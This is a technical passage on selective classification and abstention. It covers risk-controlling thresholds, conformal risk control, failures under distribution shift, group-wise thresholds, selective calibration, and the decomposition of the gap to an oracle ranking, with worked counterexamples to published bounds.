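The 2017 procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv sets a threshold for a risk limit with a margin for sampling error. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$, an accepted probability of failure $\delta$, and $m$ labelled examples drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence score.
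2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list, and count the $n$ accepted examples and the $e$ errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit $b$ on the true selective risk.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the search range each time, for $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds. Return the last threshold and its upper limit.

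The upper limit is the error rate at which seeing $e$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The procedure divides $\delta$ by $k$ because each round is another chance for the limit to be wrong. The guarantee applies to the returned limit, which is normally close to $r^*$ but can be far from it if the score ranks inputs very badly.

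The published CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with this formula. For the 1% target, the procedure accepted 78.2% of about 5,000 labelled images, with an error rate of 0.79% (roughly 31 errors in 3,911 predictions). With $\delta = 0.001$ and 13 rounds, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 0.99%. Even without dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds, a limit of 0.99% would hold with only roughly 88% confidence. The error rate on the held-out images was 0.92%, so the threshold met its target, but the claim of 99.9% confidence in an error rate below 1% looks too strong.

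Binary search works best when risk rises steadily with coverage, but real curves are jagged. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore scans the thresholds and checks an upper bound on the risk at each. *Learn then Test* (2021) computes a p-value for each threshold, also using the exact binomial distribution. Its ImageNet example excludes thresholds that accept fewer than 25 calibration images.

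With 25 accepted examples and no errors, the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence is still 11.3%. The ten predictions aren't enough to certify a 20% risk at any threshold, so a system with that target would have to abstain on everything.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee. Their method controls the expected value of a loss that depends on a setting $\lambda$, where a higher $\lambda$ makes the system more cautious. It needs $n$ labelled examples, a target $\alpha$, and a loss that never exceeds some maximum $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ rises. At the most cautious setting, the loss must not exceed $\alpha$. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the labelled examples, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

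$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a selective classifier, $\lambda$ can be the confidence threshold above which the system answers. The loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never increases this loss, because it can only turn answers into abstentions. The condition becomes $(e+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $e$ is the number of accepted errors. On the ten predictions with $\alpha = 0.2$, one accepted error is allowed, since 2/11 is 0.18 but 3/11 is 0.27. The threshold is therefore 0.70, the score of the second error, and the system answers the six inputs that score above it.

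The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input as an error, since its label is unknown. If we knew the label, we could choose the threshold so that accepted errors make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ examples. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its chance of being an accepted error would be at most $\alpha$. The real threshold is at least as strict as this one because we choose it as if the new input were an error. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the same bound holds.

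This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it holds only on average over calibration samples and new inputs, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold with a higher risk. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of missed pixels in images of gut polyps to 10%, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, though some of that variation comes from the finite test sets.

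The other difference is that the loss above measures generalized risk (selective risk times coverage), not selective risk. A system that answers 20% of inputs and gets half of them wrong has a selective risk of 50% but a generalized risk of 10%. Limiting selective risk to $r$ requires a different loss, whose average must be at most zero: $1-r$ for a wrong answer, $-r$ for a right one and 0 for an abstention. This loss isn't monotone, because raising the threshold above a right answer's confidence score turns that answer into an abstention and increases the loss from $-r$ to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity their method can fail by an arbitrary amount.

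One suggested fix is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but works well only for losses that are already nearly monotone. It is useless for selective risk, because the loss for a right answer becomes 0 and right answers no longer help to meet the condition. The condition could then never hold, so the system would always abstain.

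Theorists are still working on this problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps: monotonicity makes the chosen setting stable when one example changes, and stability gives risk control. Other stable algorithms can therefore have a guarantee without monotonicity. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares adjusting each loss with adjusting only the average risk curve. Adjusting only the average gives a lower curve, but this method compares the curve directly with $\alpha$, without the finite-sample correction.

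None of these guarantees improves the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure uses the confidence score only to sort the examples, so it accepts the same inputs after any rank-preserving map. The same is true of the conformal threshold, which moves from 0.70 to 0.604 with $T = 2$ and accepts the same six predictions. A search over fixed thresholds such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 can accept different inputs after rescaling, because those thresholds then fall at different places in the ranking. To answer more inputs under the same guarantee, a developer needs more calibration data, a more accurate classifier or a better ranking.

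### Why thresholds fail when the inputs change

Both guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data, so a change in the mix of inputs can break them. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, with error rates of 2% and 20% among those accepted. If half of the questions are easy, selective risk is 9.0%. If hard questions make up three quarters of the total, it rises to 13.8%, even though the classifier performs as before on each type.

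Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice science questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They chose a threshold for a 10% risk limit using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. The average error rate was 9.9%, so most of these violations were probably small. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence. When they used another model's confidence instead, violations fell to 31% of trials, which is still far too many.

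Changing the prompt had a worse effect. A threshold chosen under the default prompt gave an error rate of 7.3%, but the same threshold gave 20.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the model being less certain under the new prompt. But lower confidence alone should mainly reduce coverage, so accuracy at a given score had probably fallen too. A threshold fitted to the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions instead of 67.4%.

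A shift can also make a threshold far too strict. Salem and colleagues fitted a threshold to MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, and used it on the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% with a threshold fitted to the science questions. The other two models answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold.

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting are enough to restore the intended coverage, but the risk at that coverage may have changed, and measuring it requires new labels. A calibrated score doesn't avoid this problem, because the relation between score and accuracy can change too. Rabanser and Papernot treat distribution shift as a source of loss separate from ranking error and suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain or reweighting the data.

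### Separate thresholds for groups

If the selective risk in every group is at most 10%, the overall risk is at most 10% for any mix of the groups. Separate thresholds can therefore protect against a change in the mix, though not against a change within a group. In the test with extra hard questions, separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced violations from 47% to zero for Qwen3-4B and from 32% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence ranked its answers poorly, violations fell only from 15% to 11%.

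With several groups, each threshold is another chance for a guarantee to fail. Salem and colleagues divide the accepted failure probability by the number of groups, so five groups with a total of 5% get 1% each. Their groups form a hierarchy, with all questions at the top and narrower categories below. The system checks a question against the narrowest group's threshold first, and if the question fails, it tries the next broader group. The method sets each broader threshold using only the questions that failed the narrower groups' thresholds.

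On ordinary test data, a single threshold gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 7.0% at 84.9% coverage, but violated the 10% error limit in 11% of trials. The hierarchy had no violations in 500 trials and an error rate of 1.8%, but coverage fell to 47.8%. Because coverage differs, the lower error rate doesn't show that the hierarchy ranks questions better. An error rate so far below the limit also suggests that the hierarchy declines many questions it could safely answer.

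The 11% violation rate is too high, because the single threshold was supposed to fail in at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but the binomial limit they use is valid for samples of any size. A more likely cause is that they tried 100 thresholds and picked the most permissive one that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts. Noise in the test sets probably contributed too, since they counted a violation whenever the measured error rate exceeded 10%. They call the method conformal risk control, but it is closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure than to the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

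When groups have separate thresholds, rescaling all the scores with a rank-preserving map leaves the abstentions unchanged if the operator keeps each group's coverage fixed. Suppose group A's threshold is 0.80 and group B's is 0.95. The system answers an input from A that scores 0.85 and declines one from B that scores 0.90, so the accepted inputs are no longer the highest-scoring ones overall. Fixing only the overall coverage doesn't guarantee the same abstentions, because the operator could answer more inputs from A and fewer from B.

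The resulting system may be better or worse than one with a single threshold. If B's scores are overconfident, a higher threshold for B corrects the ranking between the groups. But setting the same risk limit for each group can also distort that ranking. An easy group with many near-certain answers can include some doubtful ones and stay within its limit, while a hard group may have to reject answers that are more likely to be correct. Chow's rule would instead require the same minimum probability of correctness in every group.

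### Abstaining for the sake of calibration

Sometimes the user needs a reliable probability more than a correct label. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knows the risk is 30% may plan the patient's care differently. A system that abstains on uncertain cases would withhold that risk estimate.

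Fisch and colleagues therefore propose selective calibration, in which the system abstains when its predicted probability is unreliable, whether that probability is high or low. Among accepted patients with a predicted risk of 0.3, 30% should develop cancer. In their simplest example, a predictor's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on one type of input and too low by a fixed amount on another. Accepting only the first type therefore makes the accepted predictions perfectly calibrated. A confidence threshold could not separate the two types because their scores cover the same range.

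Fisch and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a small network to choose which inputs to accept. The network uses the classifier's confidence and measures of how unusual each input is. Training penalizes it for accepting pairs of inputs that have similar confidence but outcomes far from that confidence. To prepare the network for unfamiliar data, they train it on artificially altered datasets, such as distorted images or scans resampled to change the mix of hospitals. On corrupted photographs and lung scans from a new hospital, this reduced calibration error, averaged over coverages, by 18–25% compared with simpler selection methods. On the scans, abstaining on low confidence excluded a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer, and the trained network reduced this imbalance. The approach depends on finding alterations that resemble the real change in the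 data, which is harder for scans than for photographs.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng et al., 2024) trains the selector together with a calibration method such as temperature scaling. A single temperature may not suit all inputs, so the selector can reject the ones it doesn't suit, and the temperature can fit the rest. The paper proves that in a simple model with outliers, joint training can reach zero calibration error, while selection alone, recalibration alone, or training one after the other cannot.

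Selective recalibration may reject accurate predictions. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 on two groups of inputs but is right on 99% of one and 70% of the other, the method would keep the second group, because its confidence matches its accuracy. The table shows results from Zollo and colleagues on microscope images of genetically treated cells (RxRx1) and on corrupted photographs (CIFAR-100-C). All three systems use temperature scaling, and the results for the two that abstain are averages over coverages from 50% to 100%.

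| System | RxRx1 ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Abstains on low confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Selective recalibration, trained jointly | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On both datasets, abstaining on low confidence gave the best accuracy and the worst calibration. Selective recalibration gave the best calibration of the three, but on the cell images its answers were less accurate than those given with no abstention. On those images, fitting the temperature first and then training the selector also gave a slightly lower ECE (0.036) than training them jointly.

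## How much a better ranking could gain

For a given classifier, only a different ranking of the inputs can change the risk-coverage curve. The possible gain depends on $\eta(x)$, the probability that the classifier is correct on input $x$. Ranking the inputs by $\eta(x)$ gives the best ranking that any confidence score could produce, but developers of real systems don't know $\eta$.

### The best order of inputs

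Suppose a system answers a set $A$ containing a share $c$ of all inputs. A confidence score depends only on the input, so the expected accuracy of the answers is the average of $\eta$ over $A$. Let $A^*_c$ be the share $c$ of inputs with the highest $\eta$, and let $t$ be the lowest $\eta$ in $A^*_c$.

Now compare $A^*_c$ with any other set $A$ of the same size. The inputs that belong to both sets contribute equally to both. The inputs found only in $A^*_c$ make up the same share as those found only in $A$, because the sets are equally large. But the former all have an $\eta$ of at least $t$, and the latter all have an $\eta$ of at most $t$. Exchanging the latter for the former therefore cannot lower the average, so no set of this size has a lower selective risk than $A^*_c$. (If several inputs have an $\eta$ of exactly $t$ and only some of them fit, it makes no difference which ones the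 system answers.)

The argument holds for every $c$, so sorting by $\eta$ minimises selective risk at every coverage. Any strictly increasing function of $\eta$ gives the same order, so it also minimises selective risk. For example, a score of $\eta/2$ would be badly calibrated but still optimal for abstention at matched coverage.

The ranking error, as Rabanser and Papernot define it, is the accuracy lost by answering the actual set $A_c$ instead of the best one:

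$$\text{ranking error}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A^*_c] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c]$$

Suppose a classifier receives four equally common types of input, and its accuracy is 95%, 85%, 70% and 50% on them, or 75% overall. Its confidence score ranks the 95% type highest and the 50% type lowest, but wrongly ranks the 70% type above the 85% type.

| Coverage | Accuracy of the oracle ordering | Accuracy of the best order by $\eta$ | Actual accuracy | Ranking error |
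|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

The misplaced types lower accuracy only between 25% and 75% coverage. At 75%, the system answers both types, so their order no longer affects accuracy.

### The part of the gap that no score can close

The oracle ordering's accuracy, $\text{acc}^*(c)$, is 1 up to a coverage of $a$, the classifier's overall accuracy, and $a/c$ beyond it. Adding and subtracting the accuracy of the best set splits the gap to the oracle exactly:

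$$\text{acc}^*(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A_c] = \underbrace{\text{acc}^*(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*_c]}_{\text{fixed by classifier and data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*_c] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A_c]}_{\text{ranking error}}$$

The first term is never negative, because an average of probabilities cannot exceed 1, and a share $c$ of the inputs cannot contain more correct predictions than the full set does. For a given classifier, only the second term depends on the confidence score. In the table, the gap at 50% coverage is 0.175, of which 0.1 is fixed and 0.075 is ranking error. At 75% coverage, the whole gap of 0.167 is fixed.

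In the extreme case, a classifier has the same chance of being right on every input, say 80%. The gap is then 0.2 up to 80% coverage and 0.089 at 90%, and no choice of score can reduce it. Every score is optimal here, yet E-AURC is about 0.179, the same as for a useless score. A large E-AURC alone therefore does not show that a ranking is poor.

Rabanser and Papernot say that accepting the inputs with the highest $\eta$ achieves the oracle's accuracy. They assume that the labels contain no unavoidable noise, but in their proof they also claim that inputs with $\eta = 1$ always make up at least a share $a$ of all inputs. The 80% example has no such inputs. In a simulation in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a score matches the oracle curve at several levels of accuracy, but the simulation draws the scores after checking which predictions are right. It therefore confirms the arithmetic of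 the oracle curve but doesn't show whether a score computed from the inputs could reach that curve.

The fixed term stays fixed only if the information in the input stays the same. Suppose a laboratory result splits the inputs that have an 80% chance of being classified correctly into two equal groups, with chances of 100% and 60%. A score that uses the laboratory result can then reach 100% accuracy at 50% coverage.

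At the other extreme, the input may fully determine the label, as a clear photograph of a cat does. Then $\eta$ is always 0 or 1, the fixed term disappears, and the entire gap is ranking error. This gap may still be very hard to close. With two classes, a score that separated all the wrong predictions from the right ones could be used to reverse the wrong ones, which would produce a perfect classifier. Ranking error measures the improvement possible with unlimited knowledge of the data, which may be far more than a developer can achieve.

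An ordinary test set has one label per input, so it can't show how much of the gap is fixed, but repeated labels help. Rabanser and Papernot evaluated a CIFAR-10 classifier using human-relabelled versions of the CIFAR datasets and selected the images whose labels disagreed most. The curve was lower for images with more disagreement. This is consistent with a larger fixed term, but the score may also have ranked the ambiguous images badly.

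### A bound with five terms

Rabanser and Papernot offer a more detailed account of the gap. They take two classes, 0 and 1, and write the probability of label 1 given the input as a function, here called $q(x)$. Their upper bound on the gap is the sum of five terms:

- The Bayes term is the average of $1 - \max(q, 1-q)$ over the answered inputs. This is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on them.
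- The approximation term is the average of $|\eta - q|$ over the answered inputs. It is supposed to measure how far the classifier falls short of the best one.
- The ranking error has the definition given above.
- The statistical term, $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, allows for noise in a test set of size $n$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $C$ is a constant.
- A residual term covers imperfect training and differences between the training and test data.

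The last two terms concern finite samples and practical imperfections, so the first three should bound the gap on the whole population, but they can fail to. Suppose the classifier always answers 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.3 for every input, and coverage is 30%. The classifier's accuracy is 30%, so the oracle ordering has an accuracy of 1 at this coverage, and the gap is 0.7. The Bayes term is 0.3. The approximation term is zero because $\eta$ and $q$ are both 0.3, and the ranking error is zero because the classifier is equally likely to be right on every input. The three terms add up to 0.3, less than half the gap.

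Swapping the names of the two classes makes the sum correct. The same classifier now always answers 0, and $q$ is 0.7, so the approximation term becomes $|0.3 - 0.7| = 0.4$ and the total is 0.7. A valid measure of error would not depend on how the classes are named. This sum does because $\eta$ equals $q$ whenever the classifier answers 1, even if 0 is much more likely, so the approximation term leaves out the mistake of answering 1 when 0 is more likely. The printed bound holds if the answered inputs include no such mistakes.

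The counterexample uses a very poor classifier, but better ones also violate the bound. Suppose a classifier answers 1 everywhere, is always right on 80% of the inputs, and is right 30% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 86%. At 86% coverage, the gap is 0.049 even with the best possible ranking, while the three terms add up to 0.021.

The mistake is in the first step of the proof. It drops the fixed term, $\text{acc}^*(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*_c]$, on the grounds that later terms will account for it. It replaces that term with the average difference between $\eta$ and actual correctness over the answered inputs, which is zero by the definition of $\eta$. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* states the same theorem with the same terms, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

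A correct version needs a different approximation term. Let $m = \max(q, 1-q)$ be the accuracy of the best possible classifier on an input, and measure the shortfall as $m - \eta$. Averaging over the best set then gives an exact equation for selective risk:

$$\text{selective risk}(c) = \mathbb{E}[1-m \mid A^*_c] + \mathbb{E}[m-\eta \mid A^*_c] + \text{ranking error}(c)$$

Subtracting the oracle's risk, which is zero up to coverage $a$, gives the gap. In the first counterexample, the terms are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.7 as expected.

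Rabanser and Papernot also incorrectly claim that ranking error never exceeds the share of inputs in the actual set or the best set but not both. Suppose the system answers 10% of the inputs and gets them all wrong, although it would have been right on a different 10%. The ranking error is then 1, but the share is only 0.2. The correct upper bound is the share divided by $2c$, which here is 1.

The definition of ranking error is unaffected, and so is the argument that a rank-preserving map cannot change it. The experimental measurements are also still valid, though the bound no longer explains them. In one experiment, the language models Gemma 3 4B and 12B answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, with MSP on the first token of the answer as the confidence score. The larger model had the smaller E-AURC on both, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to its greater capacity.

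| Model and test | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a useless score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, using the formula for a score with no information, and the ratio is the normalised AURC from earlier. This ratio is the same for both models on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse for the larger model on MMLU. Higher accuracy alone would shrink the gap by about this much, so these figures are no evidence that the larger model ranks its answers better.

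### Calibration and refinement

The gap identity separates out the part that a better score could improve. Measures that treat the score as a probability, such as the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, can be split in a similar way. These are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability.

Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\kappa(s)$ be the actual accuracy among inputs with score $s$. The Brier score of the confidence then splits into two parts:

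$$\mathbb{E}[(s-Z)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-\kappa(s))^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\kappa(s)(1-\kappa(s))]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part is the extra penalty for stating $s$ when the accuracy is $\kappa(s)$. The refinement part is the penalty that would remain if each score $s$ were replaced by $\kappa(s)$. It is lowest when the classifier is almost always right or almost always wrong on inputs that share a score. Other proper scoring rules split in the same way, because the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, and the excess over that minimum is the calibration part. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) also uses this property.

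A rank-preserving map leaves the groups unchanged, so it can improve only the calibration part, and sometimes it cannot reduce that part to zero. In the example with four types of input, suppose the scores are 0.99 for the 95% type, 0.90 for the 70% type, 0.80 for the 85% type and 0.60 for the 50% type. The calibration part is 0.014 and the refinement part is 0.159. A strictly increasing map can bring the calibration part close to 0.003 but no lower, because it has to keep the 70% type above the 85% type. A map that can swap these two types can reduce the calibration part to zero, which also removes the ranking error.

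Refinement measures how much you can tell about correctness from a score's value, regardless of how the values are ordered. It therefore doesn't measure ranking quality, and it is still 0.159 after the swap. If every right prediction has a score of 0.6 and every wrong one has 0.7, refinement is a perfect zero but the ranking is the worst possible.

Improving refinement requires information that the score has thrown away. The refinement part itself divides into two:

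$$\mathbb{E}[\kappa(1-\kappa)] = \mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)] + \mathbb{E}[(\eta-\kappa)^2]$$

Nothing computed from the inputs can reduce the first part. The second part is the spread of correctness probabilities among inputs with the same score. If the classifier in the example gave all four types a score of 0.75, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its refinement would be 0.188 instead of 0.159. The extra 0.029 would come from giving the same score to types with different correctness probabilities.

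The two parts can differ greatly in practical value. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) illustrate this in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* with two rain forecasters. One is calibrated and always announces a 50% chance of rain. The other correctly announces 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the remaining days announces 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, yet a user who acts on its forecasts does at least as well in every decision problem and often better. Feng and colleagues point out that some existing measures compare a forecaster only with its own recalibrated version. These measures estimate how much recalibration would help, so a provider can't use them to choose between two forecasters.

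### Predicting the classifier's own errors

A developer can train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the score leaves out usable information or is miscalibrated.

Gollakota and colleagues analyse this for a predictor that outputs a probability $p(x)$ that the label $y$ is 1. The loss can be any proper scoring rule, such as the squared error $(y-p)^2$. A loss predictor is a model that estimates this loss for each input. They compare it with the predictor's own estimate, which is the expected loss if $p$ were the true probability, or $p(1-p)$ for squared error. The loss predictor's advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the predictor's own estimate.

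Loss predictors differ in how much information they get. The weakest kind gets only $p(x)$, the next also gets the input, and the strongest also gets another representation of the input, which may come from the classifier's internal layers or from outside. For example, a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays may also have a doctor's observations.

The main result connects loss prediction with multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. If $\mathcal{C}$ is a collection of weighting functions with values between −1 and 1, each emphasising some inputs over others, the multicalibration error is

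$$\text{MCE} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p(x))\,w(x)]\,\big|$$

where $w$ may also use $p(x)$ and any further representation. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to two equally large groups, and the label is 1 for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Overall the predictor is calibrated. But a weight of 1 on the first group and −1 on the second gives a multicalibration error of 0.2. The predictor expects a squared error of 0.21 on every input, while the true average is 0.13 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. A loss predictor that sees only the 0.7 can't improve on 0.21. One that sees the group has an advantage of $0.08^2$, or 0.0064.

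Gollakota and colleagues prove that such cases always go together. For weighting functions built from a given class of loss predictors, half the largest advantage is at most the multicalibration error. That error is in turn at most the square root of the largest advantage in a slightly larger class. The reason is visible for squared error, where the difference between the actual loss and the predictor's own estimate is

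$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p)$$

A loss predictor can forecast this difference only by finding inputs on which $y - p$ is predictably positive or negative, and the predictor that outputs $p$ is miscalibrated on those inputs. At $p = 0.5$ the difference is zero whatever the label, so if a predictor always outputs 0.5, its estimate of its own squared error is exact even if it is badly miscalibrated.

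Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor on credit-default and bank-marketing data. Loss predictors had a larger advantage over predictors with a higher multicalibration error, which they measured as the worst calibration error across 13 or 15 groups of people. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated, and loss predictors had almost no advantage over them. The experiments did not test abstention.

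### Why better loss prediction need not mean better ranking

For a selective classifier, the relevant loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The classifier's estimate of this loss is $1-s$. The advantage of a second model is then the Brier score of $s$ minus the Brier score of the second model's confidence. This advantage can therefore come from calibration, refinement, or both.

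Halving the logits of the ten predictions, for example, improved only their calibration. A loss predictor that outputs one minus the rescaled score would have an advantage of about 0.012, but a system that used it to abstain would answer the same inputs as before.

Conversely, a small advantage does not guarantee a good ranking, although Rabanser and Papernot claim that it does. They bound the ranking error at any coverage by $\sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}}$, where Adv is the largest advantage of any loss predictor in the chosen class, but their proof omits a division by the coverage. Suppose 1% of inputs have a score of 0.91 and are always wrong, another 1% have a score of 0.90 and are always right, and the rest have a score of 0.80 and are right 80% of the time. Even a perfect loss predictor has an advantage of only 0.0084, which would limit the ranking error to 0.13. But at 1% coverage, the system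 answers only inputs it gets wrong, and the ranking error is 1.

A weaker guarantee does hold. If the class includes the true error probability, then Adv equals $\mathbb{E}[(s-\eta)^2]$. The actual set has at least as high an average score as the best set, so a loss of accuracy can arise only where $s$ and $\eta$ differ. Bounding those differences with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{ranking error}(c) \le \sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}/c}$$

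This is useful at moderate coverage but gives little information at very low coverage, as in the example. It also requires loss predictors good enough to find the errors, and a larger network might predict errors that a small one misses.

### The test on image classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot measured loss prediction on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, which contains photographs of cars in 196 classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the training images. After each pass through these images, they fitted a small network on the remaining 20% to predict errors from the classifier's 512 internal features, and measured its advantage on the test set. They compared ordinary training, ordinary training with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble of five networks.

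On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed during training for any of the four. On CIFAR-100, it rose strongly for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, it rose further for the ordinary network, and self-adaptive training also left some room for improvement, so only the ensemble consistently left little.

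The plots show the change in advantage since the first pass, not its size, so a flat line could mean that the second model never had an advantage or that it had a large one throughout. A rising line for the ordinary network may partly reflect growing overconfidence, which a loss predictor can correct without reordering the inputs. Overconfidence is less likely to explain the whole effect, however, because the line rises similarly with temperature scaling, which should already have removed much of it.

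Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a selective classifier is effectively as good as the oracle whenever the second model can't improve on its confidence. The classifier with an 80% chance of being right on every input is a counterexample. If its confidence is always 0.8, no loss predictor can improve on it, yet the gap to the oracle is 0.2 over most of the curve.

A more direct test would rank the same predictions by MSP and by the second model's output, then compare the two risk-coverage curves. One could also recalibrate MSP first, allowing the order to change where accuracy does not rise with the score. If the second model's output still has an advantage over a perfectly recalibrated MSP, it must contain information that MSP lacks, and the best score combining the two would lower selective risk at some coverage.

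## Methods that change the ranking

MSP reduces a network's outputs for an input to one number, which discards information that could improve the ranking. Some methods recover part of that information from the logits. Others add other information, such as the input's group, the network's internal features, a store of similar examples, or the outputs of other networks. If a method doesn't change the predicted labels, any change in the risk-coverage curve comes from the ranking. Methods that retrain the classifier also change its accuracy, which makes the source of their gains harder to identify.

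### Other functions of the same logits

A developer can compute many scores other than MSP from the logits. The simplest is the largest logit. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, and the softmax margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities. Negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and the negative Gini index, $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1$, are both highest when a single class has all the probability.

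With two classes, all of these except the largest logit rank inputs exactly as MSP does, but with three they can disagree. Two inputs in the section on temperature scaling both have an MSP of 0.576. In the first, the other two classes each have a logit 1 below the top. In the second, one class is 0.307 below the top and the third has almost no probability. The logit margin ranks the first input higher because its second-largest logit is further below the top. Negative entropy ranks the second higher (−0.68 against −0.98) because two classes share nearly all the probability. Which order is better depends on the mistakes the network makes.

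Cattelan and Silva compared such scores on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, keeping every classifier's predictions fixed. They also tested versions with one or two adjustable parameters, which they tuned on labelled images to minimise AURC. These included the temperature, which is usually tuned to minimise negative log-likelihood.

### Normalizing the logits

Their best method first subtracts the mean logit $\bar z$ from every logit, then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

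$$s = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The denominator is called the $p$-norm. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary length of a vector, and with a larger $p$ it depends more on the logits furthest from the mean. To choose $p$, the developer tries a list of values on held-out labelled images and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. If none improves noticeably on MSP, the developer keeps MSP. The method also works when a provider reveals only the softmax probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant, which subtracting the mean removes.

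Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $c = z_{\text{top}} - \bar z$ makes the score easier to compare with MSP:

$$s = \left(1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} \left|\frac{z_k - \bar z}{c}\right|^p\right)^{-1/p}$$

As with MSP, each rival class adds a term to a sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher score. Here the term depends on the ratio of the rival's logit to the top class's logit, both measured from the mean logit, rather than on the difference between them.

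Suppose a classifier has ten classes and its logits have a mean of zero. For one input, the largest logit is 9, the second-largest is 6, and the other eight are −1.875 each. For another input, the largest is 4, the second-largest is 2, and the other eight are −0.75 each. MSP ranks the first input higher (0.952 against 0.830) because the gap between its top two logits is 3 instead of 2. With $p = 5$, the normalized score ranks the second input higher (0.994 against 0.975) because its second-largest logit is half its largest, compared with two thirds for the first input.

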